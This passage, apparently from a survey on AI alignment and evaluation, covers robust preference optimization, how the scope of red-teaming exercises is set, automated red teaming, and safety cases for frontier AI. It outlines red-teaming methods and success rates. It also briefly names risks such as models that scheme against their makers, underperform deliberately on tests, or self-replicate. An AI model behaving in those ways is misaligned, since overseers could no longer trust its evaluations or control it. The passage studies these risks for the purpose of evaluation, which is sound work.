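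For their main test, Jian and Yang used short social-media texts and an automatic reward for expressing fear and, to a lesser extent, anger. They clustered the texts by similarity into six groups. At test time they made the groups equally large, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, or gave anger more weight than fear. The table shows how often a small model ranked pairs correctly in the group where it did worst.

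| Training | Group shares changed | All three changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Wasserstein ball around all the data | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| TPO, groups only | 76.8% | 76.1% |
| TPO, prompts only | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| TPO, labels only | 78.0% | 76.1% |
| TPO, all three | 81.7% | 79.9% |

The uncertainty set over group shares hardly helped, even when only the shares changed. One reason may be that its radius was too small. Making the groups equal moved about 32 per cent of the weight between them, while the largest radius Jian and Yang tried allowed 20 per cent. They chose the radii by average accuracy on validation data with the same mix as the training data, which does not measure how well the model handles a different mix. They acknowledge that they have no principled rule for choosing radii. On a second model, full TPO beat ordinary DPO by only 0.6 points when everything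 changed.

Some patterns of preference don't fit any reward. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Nash learning* handles such cycles using a table of how often people prefer each answer to every other. The goal is a policy, often a random mixture of answers, that no rival policy beats on average.

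The table is only an estimate. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, therefore use a set of plausible tables *p* around the estimate p̂:

$$\sum_{i<j}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{\hat p_{ij}}+(1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-\hat p_{ij}}\right]\le\rho$$

Worst-case training looks for the policy with the best win rate against its strongest rival under the worst preference table within a given radius. A radius of 0.1 lets that table reverse a 52 per cent majority, which requires a radius of less than 0.001, but not an 80 per cent majority, which would require about 0.22. Experts or users are expected to choose the radius, though a developer can also derive one from sampling error.

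In 60 invented games, each with one narrow majority, a policy trained at radius 0.2 improved the worst case at that radius in every game. When the real uncertainty was 0.05, a policy trained at 0.4 did worse on average than ordinary Nash learning and did not beat it in any game.

The next test used 8,000 prompts from film reviews. Three scoring formulas stood in for annotators who like detailed, concise or balanced text, and training assumed an equal mix of the three. Ahmed and colleagues then drew other mixes at random. At every combination of radii, the robust policy beat the ordinary one under at least 77 per cent of these mixes. The smallest training radius gave the best results, even against mixes far outside it. In a third test, on summaries, three language models not used in training served as judges. They chose the robust policy's summary for 49 to 73 per cent of prompts, and the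 best radius depended on which model was judging.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, a paper from July, consider annotators who rank several answers at once. Their set allows the recorded ranking to be wrong with probability up to ρ, which gives the loss

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{recorded ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\sigma}\,\ell(\sigma)$$

where σ runs over all possible rankings. Ten answers have more than 3.6 million rankings, but the worst one is always the reverse of the model's own order, so a computer can find it by sorting.

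They tested this by corrupting the rankings in a training set that had four answers per prompt. The table shows how closely an eight-billion-parameter model's ranking matched uncorrupted rankings after training, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Training rankings | Not robust | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40% have their closest pair swapped | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
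| All have a worse answer moved to first place | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

In the last row, every training ranking was wrong. A radius of 0.10 is closer to that error rate than 0.05, yet it did worse than no robustness, so the radius doesn't work as an estimate of how often rankings are wrong. In practice it is a setting to tune, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

Their uncertainty set also treats disagreement as error. An annotator who sincerely prefers the fourth answer looks the same as one who clicked the wrong button. MaxMin-RLHF is designed to put the sincere annotator in a cluster with its own reward. The developer decides which treatment is right before training begins.

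### Two policies and two rules

Even with reliable rewards for every group, the developer needs a rule for combining them. Take two policies and two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Policy Y | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Maximin picks Y. Compared with X, Y leaves group 1 worse off by 0.45 and group 2 better off by 0.05. Group 1 could get at most 0.90 and group 2 at most 0.40. X falls short of these figures by at most 0.05 and Y by up to 0.45, so Savage's minimax-regret rule picks X. The average also favours X unless group 2 makes up more than 90 per cent of people.

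The choice between maximin and minimax regret is a value judgement about whether it matters more how well off a group ends up or how far it falls short of what it could have had. As with the flood barrier, adding an option can also change which option is best under minimax regret.

Chakraborty and colleagues defend maximin with an egalitarian principle from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. The principle, which they take from Amartya Sen, is that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. People shouldn't get worse answers because they belong to a small group, and ordinary training already favours the majority. Maximin can also be defended to people who care only about the average. *MPO* (2025) points out that maximin is closely related to maximizing a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. As in Group DRO, the average result can't be worse than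 the worst group's result, whatever the mix of users. This is a good reason to use maximin for a product entering an unfamiliar market, but a weak one when the developer already knows who the users are.

The obvious objection is that maximin ignores how many people must sacrifice. It would still pick Y if group 1 had a million members and group 2 had ten. Savage called the minimax rule undemocratic for this reason when he imagined a committee using it. A group that no policy can satisfy also determines the result, much as the blurred photographs did in Group DRO.

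Some preferences arguably shouldn't count at all. If one cluster consists of annotators who enjoy insults aimed at another group, maximin gives their reward the same protection as anyone else's. The formula provides no grounds for excluding that cluster, so someone has to decide to exclude it.

### Different answers for different groups

In the example, the conflict disappears if the system can follow policy X for group 1 and policy Y for group 2. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops this idea for systems that know something about each user. The developer names the groups in advance, and they may overlap. For each group, the method keeps a weight and a *lottery*, which gives the probability of each answer. A user gets a blend of the lotteries of all their groups, and each comparison updates only the groups that include the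 person who made it.

Like minimax regret, the method judges each group by its own best achievable result, but it uses a ratio. A group's *distortion* is the average benefit it would get from its best single lottery, divided by what it actually gets. As data accumulate, the method's upper bound on every group's distortion approaches

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. The limit is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.07 when β is 4. More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because someone who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is. Brodkey and colleagues show that no method can guarantee less in the worst case from one comparison per person.

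Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. After looking at a reserved sample, they used their judgement to choose the groups, which were everyone plus five defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The method's average distortion in the worst group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population and 1.12 for serving a coffee at random. Compared with serving a coffee at random, training on the whole population raised average welfare but lowered it for several of the groups.

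This solution works only when one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else. Two groups can't each have their own version of a public notice or of a rule about what the system refuses to do.

### People missing from the set

All these methods start from the people whose choices are in the data. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, describe a *preference coverage gap*, the set of preferences that are not close to any in the training data. They represent a preference, such as a certain balance between helpfulness and length, as a direction. When a user asks for an unusual balance, their method generates answers for several nearby balances and picks the one that best fits the request. It won up to 69 per cent of comparisons with a method that generated the same number of answers for the requested balance alone.

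The method works only if users can state what they want and the reward model is accurate for unusual preferences. It can't help someone whose concern is neither helpfulness nor length, such as a reader who finds the answers disrespectful to their religion.

Enlarging the radius does not reliably fix this either. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a set that is "too narrow, miscentered, or based on biased feedback" can preserve or amplify undesirable preferences. Suppose 30 per cent of users would reverse the annotators' choice on some question, but none of them was an annotator. A label radius of 0.1 excludes the real distribution of preferences. A radius of 0.3 includes it, but the model still favours the annotators' answer, only less strongly.

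Groups can also be lost after people have given their preferences, when the data are clustered. With two clusters, MaxMin-RLHF puts a third kind of annotator into whichever cluster fits them better, and that cluster's reward again averages different preferences. Jian and Yang cluster texts by similarity, so high worst-group accuracy is not evidence of how the model treats different kinds of people. Of the tests described here, only the coffee study measured success by people's own ratings. The others used language models, reward models or formulas instead.

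Sampling more people helps, but small groups need very large samples. For a given accuracy, Brodkey and colleagues' method needs ten times as many comparisons if the smallest group is 1 per cent of the population instead of 10 per cent. If a developer picks 60 annotators at random, as many as in the main MaxMin-RLHF test, there is about a 30 per cent chance of missing a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population. If the sample does include the group, it will usually have only one or two of its members, too few to form a cluster.

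## How the scope of red teaming is set

A red team is a small sample of people. What its members know and care about limits the failures they look for, and the developer that recruits them sets further limits before they begin. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI organizes red teaming with outside experts. The company makes four main decisions.

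1. Which areas to test, and which people to recruit for them.
2. Which version of the model to give them.
3. How they reach the model, and what instructions they get.
4. In what form they report their findings.

OpenAI's staff usually choose the areas to test first, because they have seen the early test results. Ideally they outline a threat model for each area by asking "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" They gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for the language model GPT-4, and were more concerned with misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. The outside testers can then narrow the areas or add to them.

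Each choice of version has a drawback. Testers with an early version that has no safeguards can learn what the model can do, but OpenAI may have changed it by the time they report. Testers with a nearly finished version can try its safeguards, though some protections, such as monitoring and account bans, may not yet be running. Testers with the released product can examine the full system, but by then the public is using it too.

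Ahmad and colleagues never write these decisions as an optimization problem, but together they fix the worst result that an exercise can report:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \; J\big(M_v(x)\big)$$

Here 𝒮 is everything the testers might try, M_v(x) is how version *v* of the model responds, and *J* is how serious the reviewers judge that response to be. The choice of areas, testers, instructions and access determines 𝒮, the uncertainty set. Unlike a norm ball, 𝒮 has no definition that anyone could check an input against. Nobody can list everything a dozen chemists would have typed in two weeks, so after a failure it may be impossible to tell whether the input that caused it was in 𝒮.

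Even when 𝒮 is wide, red teaming can miss a failure because of the version tested or how reviewers judge the findings. People testing the speech feature of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. A team with only the text version could not have found this, and a team told to report only breaches of existing policy might have left it out. When no existing policy covers a finding, OpenAI decides whether to write a new one or change what it wants the model to do.

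### OpenAI's list of catastrophic risks

OpenAI has a written list of the gravest risks, first published in a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing models and deciding whether to release them (OpenAI, 2023). The first list had four *tracked categories*: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model copying itself and doing AI research. OpenAI described these as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

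The company conceded that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophe that nobody had yet identified. It planned to follow new research, watch for misuse, and keep reviewing whether the list needed another category. This approach is sensible, but somebody still has to notice a risk before any test covers it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, introduced five criteria for a tracked category. The risk must be:

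- plausible, so that someone can trace a path from the model's abilities to the harm;
- measurable, so that tests can closely track it;
- severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- new, in that nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021;
- immediate or impossible to remedy.

The second criterion is the most troubling, because a risk can be serious before anyone knows how to measure it. OpenAI puts some of these risks into *research categories*, which it studies without promising to measure them for every major release.

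OpenAI changed three of the framework's four original categories. It split up model autonomy, tracking self-improvement but moving self-replication and long independent action to research because it thought their threat models were immature. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to research, since nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It removed persuasion from the framework, explaining that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI still bans political manipulation and investigates influence operations.

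That explanation rests on a new definition of what belongs on the list, not on test results. Recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model that remained above medium after safeguards. Dropping the category removed that limit, though this doesn't establish why OpenAI dropped it. Fortune (2025) found safety experts divided over the new version, though some praised its clearer categories. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. The new version also has no section on unknown unknowns, although OpenAI still promises to review the categories periodically.

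Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, when it announced that it was expanding its risk domains, mainly by adding harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*).

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) put manipulation back on one of its own lists of risks when it announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the company's own. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. A risk can therefore be on the list without a test that could delay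 a release.

Independent testers use different lists of risks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in 2026, covers nine risk areas. Four are catastrophic: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Gray Swan calls the other five general: security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias.

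| Risk | OpenAI's 2023 framework | OpenAI's 2025 framework | OpenAI's 2026 legal framework | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Listed | Catastrophic |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research | Listed | No area of its own |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Listed | No area of its own |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Dropped | Listed, exploratory | Catastrophic |
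| Autonomy or loss of control | Tracked | Partly tracked, partly research | Listed | Catastrophic |
| Bias and data protection | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | General |

OpenAI's red teams test for bias and privacy, but those results don't trigger the framework's limits on release. Only chemical and biological weapons are firmly included in all four columns. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework again in August 2026.

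### How instructions change the findings

If scope matters this much, changing only the instructions should change what testers find. In November 2026, Feffer, Qian and colleagues tested this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words of rules and definitions. Then they ran an experiment with AI models as the testers.

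They took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each one to name a different harm. The rewrites covered three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds), each at three levels of detail. The broadest instructions named only the kind of harm, and the narrowest named one specific example. This gave 45 sets of instructions. For each set, the same attacking model wrote and refined 100 prompts, which went to five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The table gives the success rates.

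| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions lowered the success rate for two kinds of harm, and the rebound in the last row comes entirely from the third kind. Feffer and colleagues think that specific instructions focus the search, which helps unless the model is heavily guarded against the named harm or the harm is too narrow to explore.

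They also estimated how much each choice mattered with the others held constant. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 20 and 21 per cent respectively. So a developer that reports a low success rate may have a safer model or may have tested for a different harm, and the two effects are of similar size.

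Instructions with examples had a success rate of 21.7 per cent, compared with 14.4 per cent for those without. Instructions that defined the harm had a success rate of 15.1 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent for those that didn't. These two comparisons are weaker evidence because Feffer and colleagues did not vary the examples and definitions separately from the five original texts, which also differed in other ways.

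The main results held when a stronger model wrote the attacks or served as the target, but the instructions' level of detail, length, examples and definitions together explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they revealed. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision. Their experiment suggests that the wording of instructions matters even for the harms they mention, at least when the testers are AI models.

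### Lists that testers inherit

Interviews with human testers give a better idea of what goes unexamined. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One was on a four-person team checking a program that comments on social-media posts. Each member had a set of keywords to watch, and the team's discussions never went beyond those words. Another, an outside expert, helped test a government chatbot using a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. The testers wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms.

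A keyword list is a written uncertainty set, so anyone can check what it covers. But it covers only specific words, so it can miss an answer that tells a patient to take a dangerous dose.

Some limits came from managers rather than lists. Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after the software had been built, when a serious finding would mean expensive changes. One had tested a weather-forecasting system. When the team interrupted its sensors, managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop, because they wanted the defenders to win. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, since regulators were unlikely to single it out. These accounts come from a few people, more than half with less than a year's experience, so they show that such pressure exists but not how common it is.

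Researchers who choose their own tests often adopt someone else's categories. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had made or reused collections of test prompts. The ten who reused a collection mostly accepted its definition of harm. One took mainly prompts about illegal activity, judging fake news about celebrities less severe. People who made their own collections also had to decide what to include. A team studying stigma kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

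A long list can also be less varied than it looks. One participant worked with a collection of more than 100 harmful actions and found that most were rewordings of the same few. None of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

### What automated red teaming can find

Automated red teaming makes these inherited categories more important, because a program needs a description of what to look for. A developer typically gives a language model a description of a risk and asks for many test prompts. The program sends them to the target model, a judge scores the answers, and the program revises the prompts that failed. Automated tests can also start from human findings. After people had tested DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like theirs. Ahmad and colleagues value this approach because the tests are easy to repeat on later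 models.

Such a program is good at finding new wordings that provoke a known harm. It reports an unknown harm only if the generator happens to write a prompt that provokes it, which is more likely if the generator's instructions are broad, and the judge then scores the answer as harmful even though its scoring rules describe something else. A program testing for help with weapons might receive an answer that pushes a lonely user away from their family, and the judge would score it as safe because it contains nothing about weapons.

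An automated search can come across unlisted harms without anyone finding out. To find them, people would have to read some of the answers that scored as safe, and the volume makes this difficult. One organizer of red-teaming competitions told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a single event had produced more than two million conversations. Coverage measures don't reveal these harms either if they only count how many of the listed categories the prompts touch.

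### Proposals for a wider scope

Security specialists would start by writing down the threat model. This doesn't guarantee a wide scope, but it lets outsiders see what the testers left out. Feffer and colleagues similarly propose that developers publish their instructions or, if the text is too dangerous to release, describe it along 13 dimensions such as length, tester expertise and time allowed. This would take little effort and let readers compare exercises that now look alike but tested different things.

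A threat model borrowed from computer security usually assumes an attacker, but many harms occur without one. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues give the example of a model that reinforces racial stereotypes or serves speakers of some dialects badly. They want testers to begin with the context in which people will use a system, and to involve experts on the harm in question. Ren and colleagues recommend studying both malicious and vulnerable users, and testing throughout development, while changes are still easy to make. One of their interviewees, who worked on an AI therapist, had consulted psychologists. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but users found them confusing or unsatisfying when an AI sent them, which the psychologists had not foreseen. This broader approach is difficult because it has no natural stopping point and requires companies to pay for findings that some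 of their managers would rather not hear.

A third proposal is to open the exercise to the public. Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. In the latest, in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models. About 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded, and roughly a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. But Gray Swan uses the competitions as a source of attacks, while its own researchers write the benchmarks. The competition organizer whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed likewise gave participants specific scenarios and constraints. These competitions bring in a much wider range of attackers, and more of them than any company could hire, but they add little to the list of harms being tested.

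Participants can define the harms only if the organizers leave the categories open and sort the findings afterwards. One researcher in the same interviews did something like this, collecting conversations in which ordinary users had tried to make a chatbot misbehave and grouping them into six types of risk. Another instead fixed 22 categories before holding test sessions in Spanish and Basque. Open categories can include harms that nobody expected, but the researcher still decides which type each conversation belongs to, and another researcher might decide differently. People who enjoy provoking chatbots also may not be the people chatbots harm.

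### The case for a narrow scope

The best argument for a short list of harms is that a shallow test of a grave danger is nearly worthless, and no developer could test in depth for every harm that someone might name. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wanted to "go deep" in a few categories so that it could hire specialists for each and look for the worst case. Its tests for biological weapons cover five stages of creating a threat, from the idea to the release, and may include laboratory studies. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

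Testing a category in depth can also lead to action. In August 2026, OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra in cybersecurity, one of the categories it tracks. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out the highest level of danger and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had confirmed that level. The result was hard to ignore because the threshold had been defined in advance. A vague instruction to look for anything harmful would not have provided such a threshold.

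Fixed tests also make models comparable. Gray Swan has put 54 models through the same test of safeguards against chemical misuse. A single attempt succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If each model's testers had chosen which harms to test, nobody could interpret the difference. Some researchers reuse old prompt collections, despite their gaps, for the same reason.

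Whether a developer should test one category deeply or many categories less thoroughly depends on what it wants to know. Suppose there is money for 1,000 tests, and in each of 20 categories one test in 500 would reveal a serious failure. Spending all the tests on one category gives an 86 per cent chance of finding the failure there. Dividing them equally gives less than a 10 per cent chance in each category, but on average reveals failures in nearly two of the 20. The narrow exercise is better if one category is much more dangerous than the rest, or if a decision about release depends on it. Otherwise the broad exercise is better, because on average it finds failures in more categories. To choose between them, the developer has to rank the harms before testing, including some it has never measured.

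## Safety cases and the hazards missing from the list

A developer that has to rank harms before measuring them can at least write down its reasons so that others can question them. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced a document for this purpose, the safety case, in 1965. The regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that its plant meets it. This leaves more for the operator to decide than an agreed list of design-basis accidents does. The offshore, railway and aviation industries later adopted safety cases.

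AI researchers took up the idea in 2024. That March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or is honest (trustworthiness), or a trusted head of security may report that it is safe (deference). Developers at the time relied mostly on inability, arguing that their models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. The UK's AI Safety Institute made safety cases a research programme that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies.

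### From the top claim down to the evidence

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out the structure for cyberattacks. The author of a case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can settle each of them. One branch of their template runs like this:

1. The system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind.
2. It poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
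3. It gives attackers no significant help with conventional attacks.
4. With its help, a technical person who is not a security expert still can't attack critical infrastructure as well as a trainee in cybersecurity could.
5. It scores below such a trainee on practice puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a computer to find a hidden string.

Whenever a safety case divides a claim into parts, it also needs a *completeness claim* that the parts together cover the whole. Without one, the broader claim doesn't follow, because a model that is safe in three listed respects may be dangerous in a fourth. The template contains several completeness claims.

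| What the author divides | Completeness claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| All risks | The case covers every major kind of risk, and the risks are acceptable together | Outside assessments, standard hazard analyses |
| Cyberattacks | Every attack is either conventional or novel | True by definition |
| Conventional attacks | The chosen attack scenarios are adequate | Outside experts' work or checks |
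| Reasons a test might understate ability | Testers' lack of effort and deliberate underperformance by the model are the only important ones | None, an assumption |

Dividing attacks into conventional and novel covers every attack, as any list does once it has a category for everything else, but nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline. They admit that harm could spread before anyone reacts and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

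For conventional attacks, they suggest testing the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This works if attacks differ mainly in difficulty, but it would miss an attack that is hard for people and easy for a language model. They describe uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete as "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases.

### How much a missing hazard adds

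Suppose a case lists five hazards and shows that each has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so can't exceed the sum, which is 5 in 10,000. The total also includes whatever the list leaves out:

$$\Pr(\text{catastrophe}) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \;+\; \Pr(\text{incomplete}) \times \Pr(\text{catastrophe from a missing hazard} \mid \text{incomplete})$$

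If there is a 5 per cent chance that the list is incomplete, and a 1 per cent chance that a missing hazard then causes a catastrophe, the last term is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000. The listed hazards together contribute the same amount, so the total is 1 in 1,000, the limit Clymer and colleagues use as an example of an acceptable risk.

Making every listed hazard ten times less likely would reduce the total risk only from 10 to 5.5 in 10,000. To bring the risk from unlisted hazards down to 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to be 99 per cent sure that the list is complete. These percentages are invented, and a developer would struggle to replace them with measured ones, because hazards that nobody has noticed can't be counted.

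Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in an argument. They expanded a small piece of the cyber template, the claim that a developer could detect a novel attack and take its model offline within seven days. It has seven parts: three claims supported by evidence, three assumptions about that evidence, and an assumption that joins the claims. If the parts are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1. By either method, 95 per cent confidence in the whole requires about 99.3 per cent in every part. With rougher figures, including 60 per cent for detecting an attack in time, confidence in the whole was 20 per cent by the first method and zero by the second.

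A full case has many more parts, and its completeness claims are among the hardest to support. Practitioners are also wary of such calculations. In an earlier interview study of how 19 practitioners gain confidence in safety cases, 13 had negative views of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

To get more reproducible probabilities, Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a small language model estimate the probability that each of eight known objections to the cyber template would hold. Seven of the estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent, and ten repeated runs gave similar answers. The procedure is therefore consistent, but the models could be wrong in the same way each time. The models also could not estimate the probability of an objection they had not been given.

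### Defeaters and a question about the unknown

People who review safety cases call such an objection a *defeater*. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the claim that its battery has enough charge for the flight. There are three kinds of defeater for this claim. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log showing that the battery ran out on an identical flight. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a battery monitor that nobody calibrated. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason that the evidence doesn't support the claim even if it is accurate. For example, the battery reading may be correct, but the wind may be too strong for the drone to complete the flight on that charge.

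A single missing hazard refutes the claim that a hazard list is complete, but no number of fruitless searches can prove that claim. Under the method that Barrett and colleagues followed, an unanswered defeater like this leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top-level claim.

To help authors find defeaters, Barrett and colleagues wrote a checklist of 19 questions about faulty reasoning, future uncertainty, completeness and cognitive bias. One question is whether the developer has considered how the system interacts with surrounding infrastructure. Another, under the heading of unknown unknowns, is whether the developer has "acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable". Their example of a good answer is to point out the limits of the evidence and draw up a plan for monitoring unforeseen risks.

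A yes to that question establishes that the developer has a monitoring plan, and nothing about whether the list is complete. The paper's own way of weighing evidence makes this clear. The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much it changes the probability of a claim, which here is

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{complete}\mid \text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{complete})} \;=\; \frac{\Pr(\text{yes}\mid\text{complete})}{\Pr(\text{yes})}$$

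Any developer can truthfully say yes, whatever its list contains. Both probabilities on the right are then 1, and the answer changes nothing.

A real search for missing hazards can change the estimated chance that the list is incomplete. Suppose reviewers would find a missing hazard 70 per cent of the time if there were one. If they search and find none, the 5 per cent chance of an incomplete list falls to about 1.6 per cent. The checklist is more useful where it prompts such a search. One of its questions is about the availability heuristic, the habit of considering only what comes easily to mind. The example answer is to include a threat that nobody is discussing in the literature, which a developer can't do without finding one.

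Monitoring doesn't remove the problem either because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, a developer can't be confident of detecting something novel. Their method requires a risk assessment of that remaining doubt, but nobody can convincingly assess the risk from an unknown hazard. They suggest relying more on resilience, much as reactor operators keep portable pumps for a loss of power from any cause.

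Gohar and colleagues searched 20 years of literature for safety arguments with published defeaters and found six, in ten papers. They built their classification from these, and warn that a classification of past defeaters may overlook emerging risks.

### The critique from safety engineering

In March 2026, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers had adopted the term "safety case" without most of the work it involves in other industries. Engineers in those industries identify hazards from the start of development until they retire the system. AI researchers usually begin with a few catastrophes, such as a model that schemes against its makers or helps someone build a weapon, and argue just before release that the finished model can't cause them. The sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) follows this pattern. It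 adopts the focus of developers' existing safety policies on catastrophic risks from certain dangerous capabilities.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan think this is inconsistent as well as narrow. Giving a system the wrong goal is a well-known hazard. They ask whether it counts only if it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. A model that flatters its users could also do psychological harm without causing a catastrophe. They compare testing at release with aircraft engineering, where engineers' decisions throughout development make an aircraft safe, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

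They propose that AI developers adopt the usual procedure:

1. Define the system and its setting, and identify the hazards.
2. Remove each hazard by design if possible, or else make it less likely or less harmful.
3. Keep a log of the hazards and of what anyone did about them.
4. Have a named person accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it further.
5. Build the safety case from these records, with evidence from development, release and use.

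In British practice, the person in step 4 may stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Feakins, Habli and Morgan hope this rule will help with existential catastrophe, whose severity looks infinite in a calculation that multiplies probability by harm. But if the harm really counts as infinite, no cost is out of proportion to it, so the person could never stop under this rule.

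The proposal is strongest on record-keeping and on decisions during development, such as removing information about weapons from the training data. It helps less with finding missing hazards. The paper's worked example has only two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The authors took both from the literature they criticize, and say there are many others.

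Defenders of present practice can also reply that the established methods depend on knowing how a system is put together. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask how each part could fail. In systems-theoretic process analysis, they draw a diagram of who or what controls what, then ask what would happen if each command were missing, wrong or badly timed. Engineers can show that they examined every part or every arrow in the diagram, but not that the diagram includes everything that matters. A general-purpose language model also has no list of parts with known functions, and people can use it for purposes that nobody included in the diagram.

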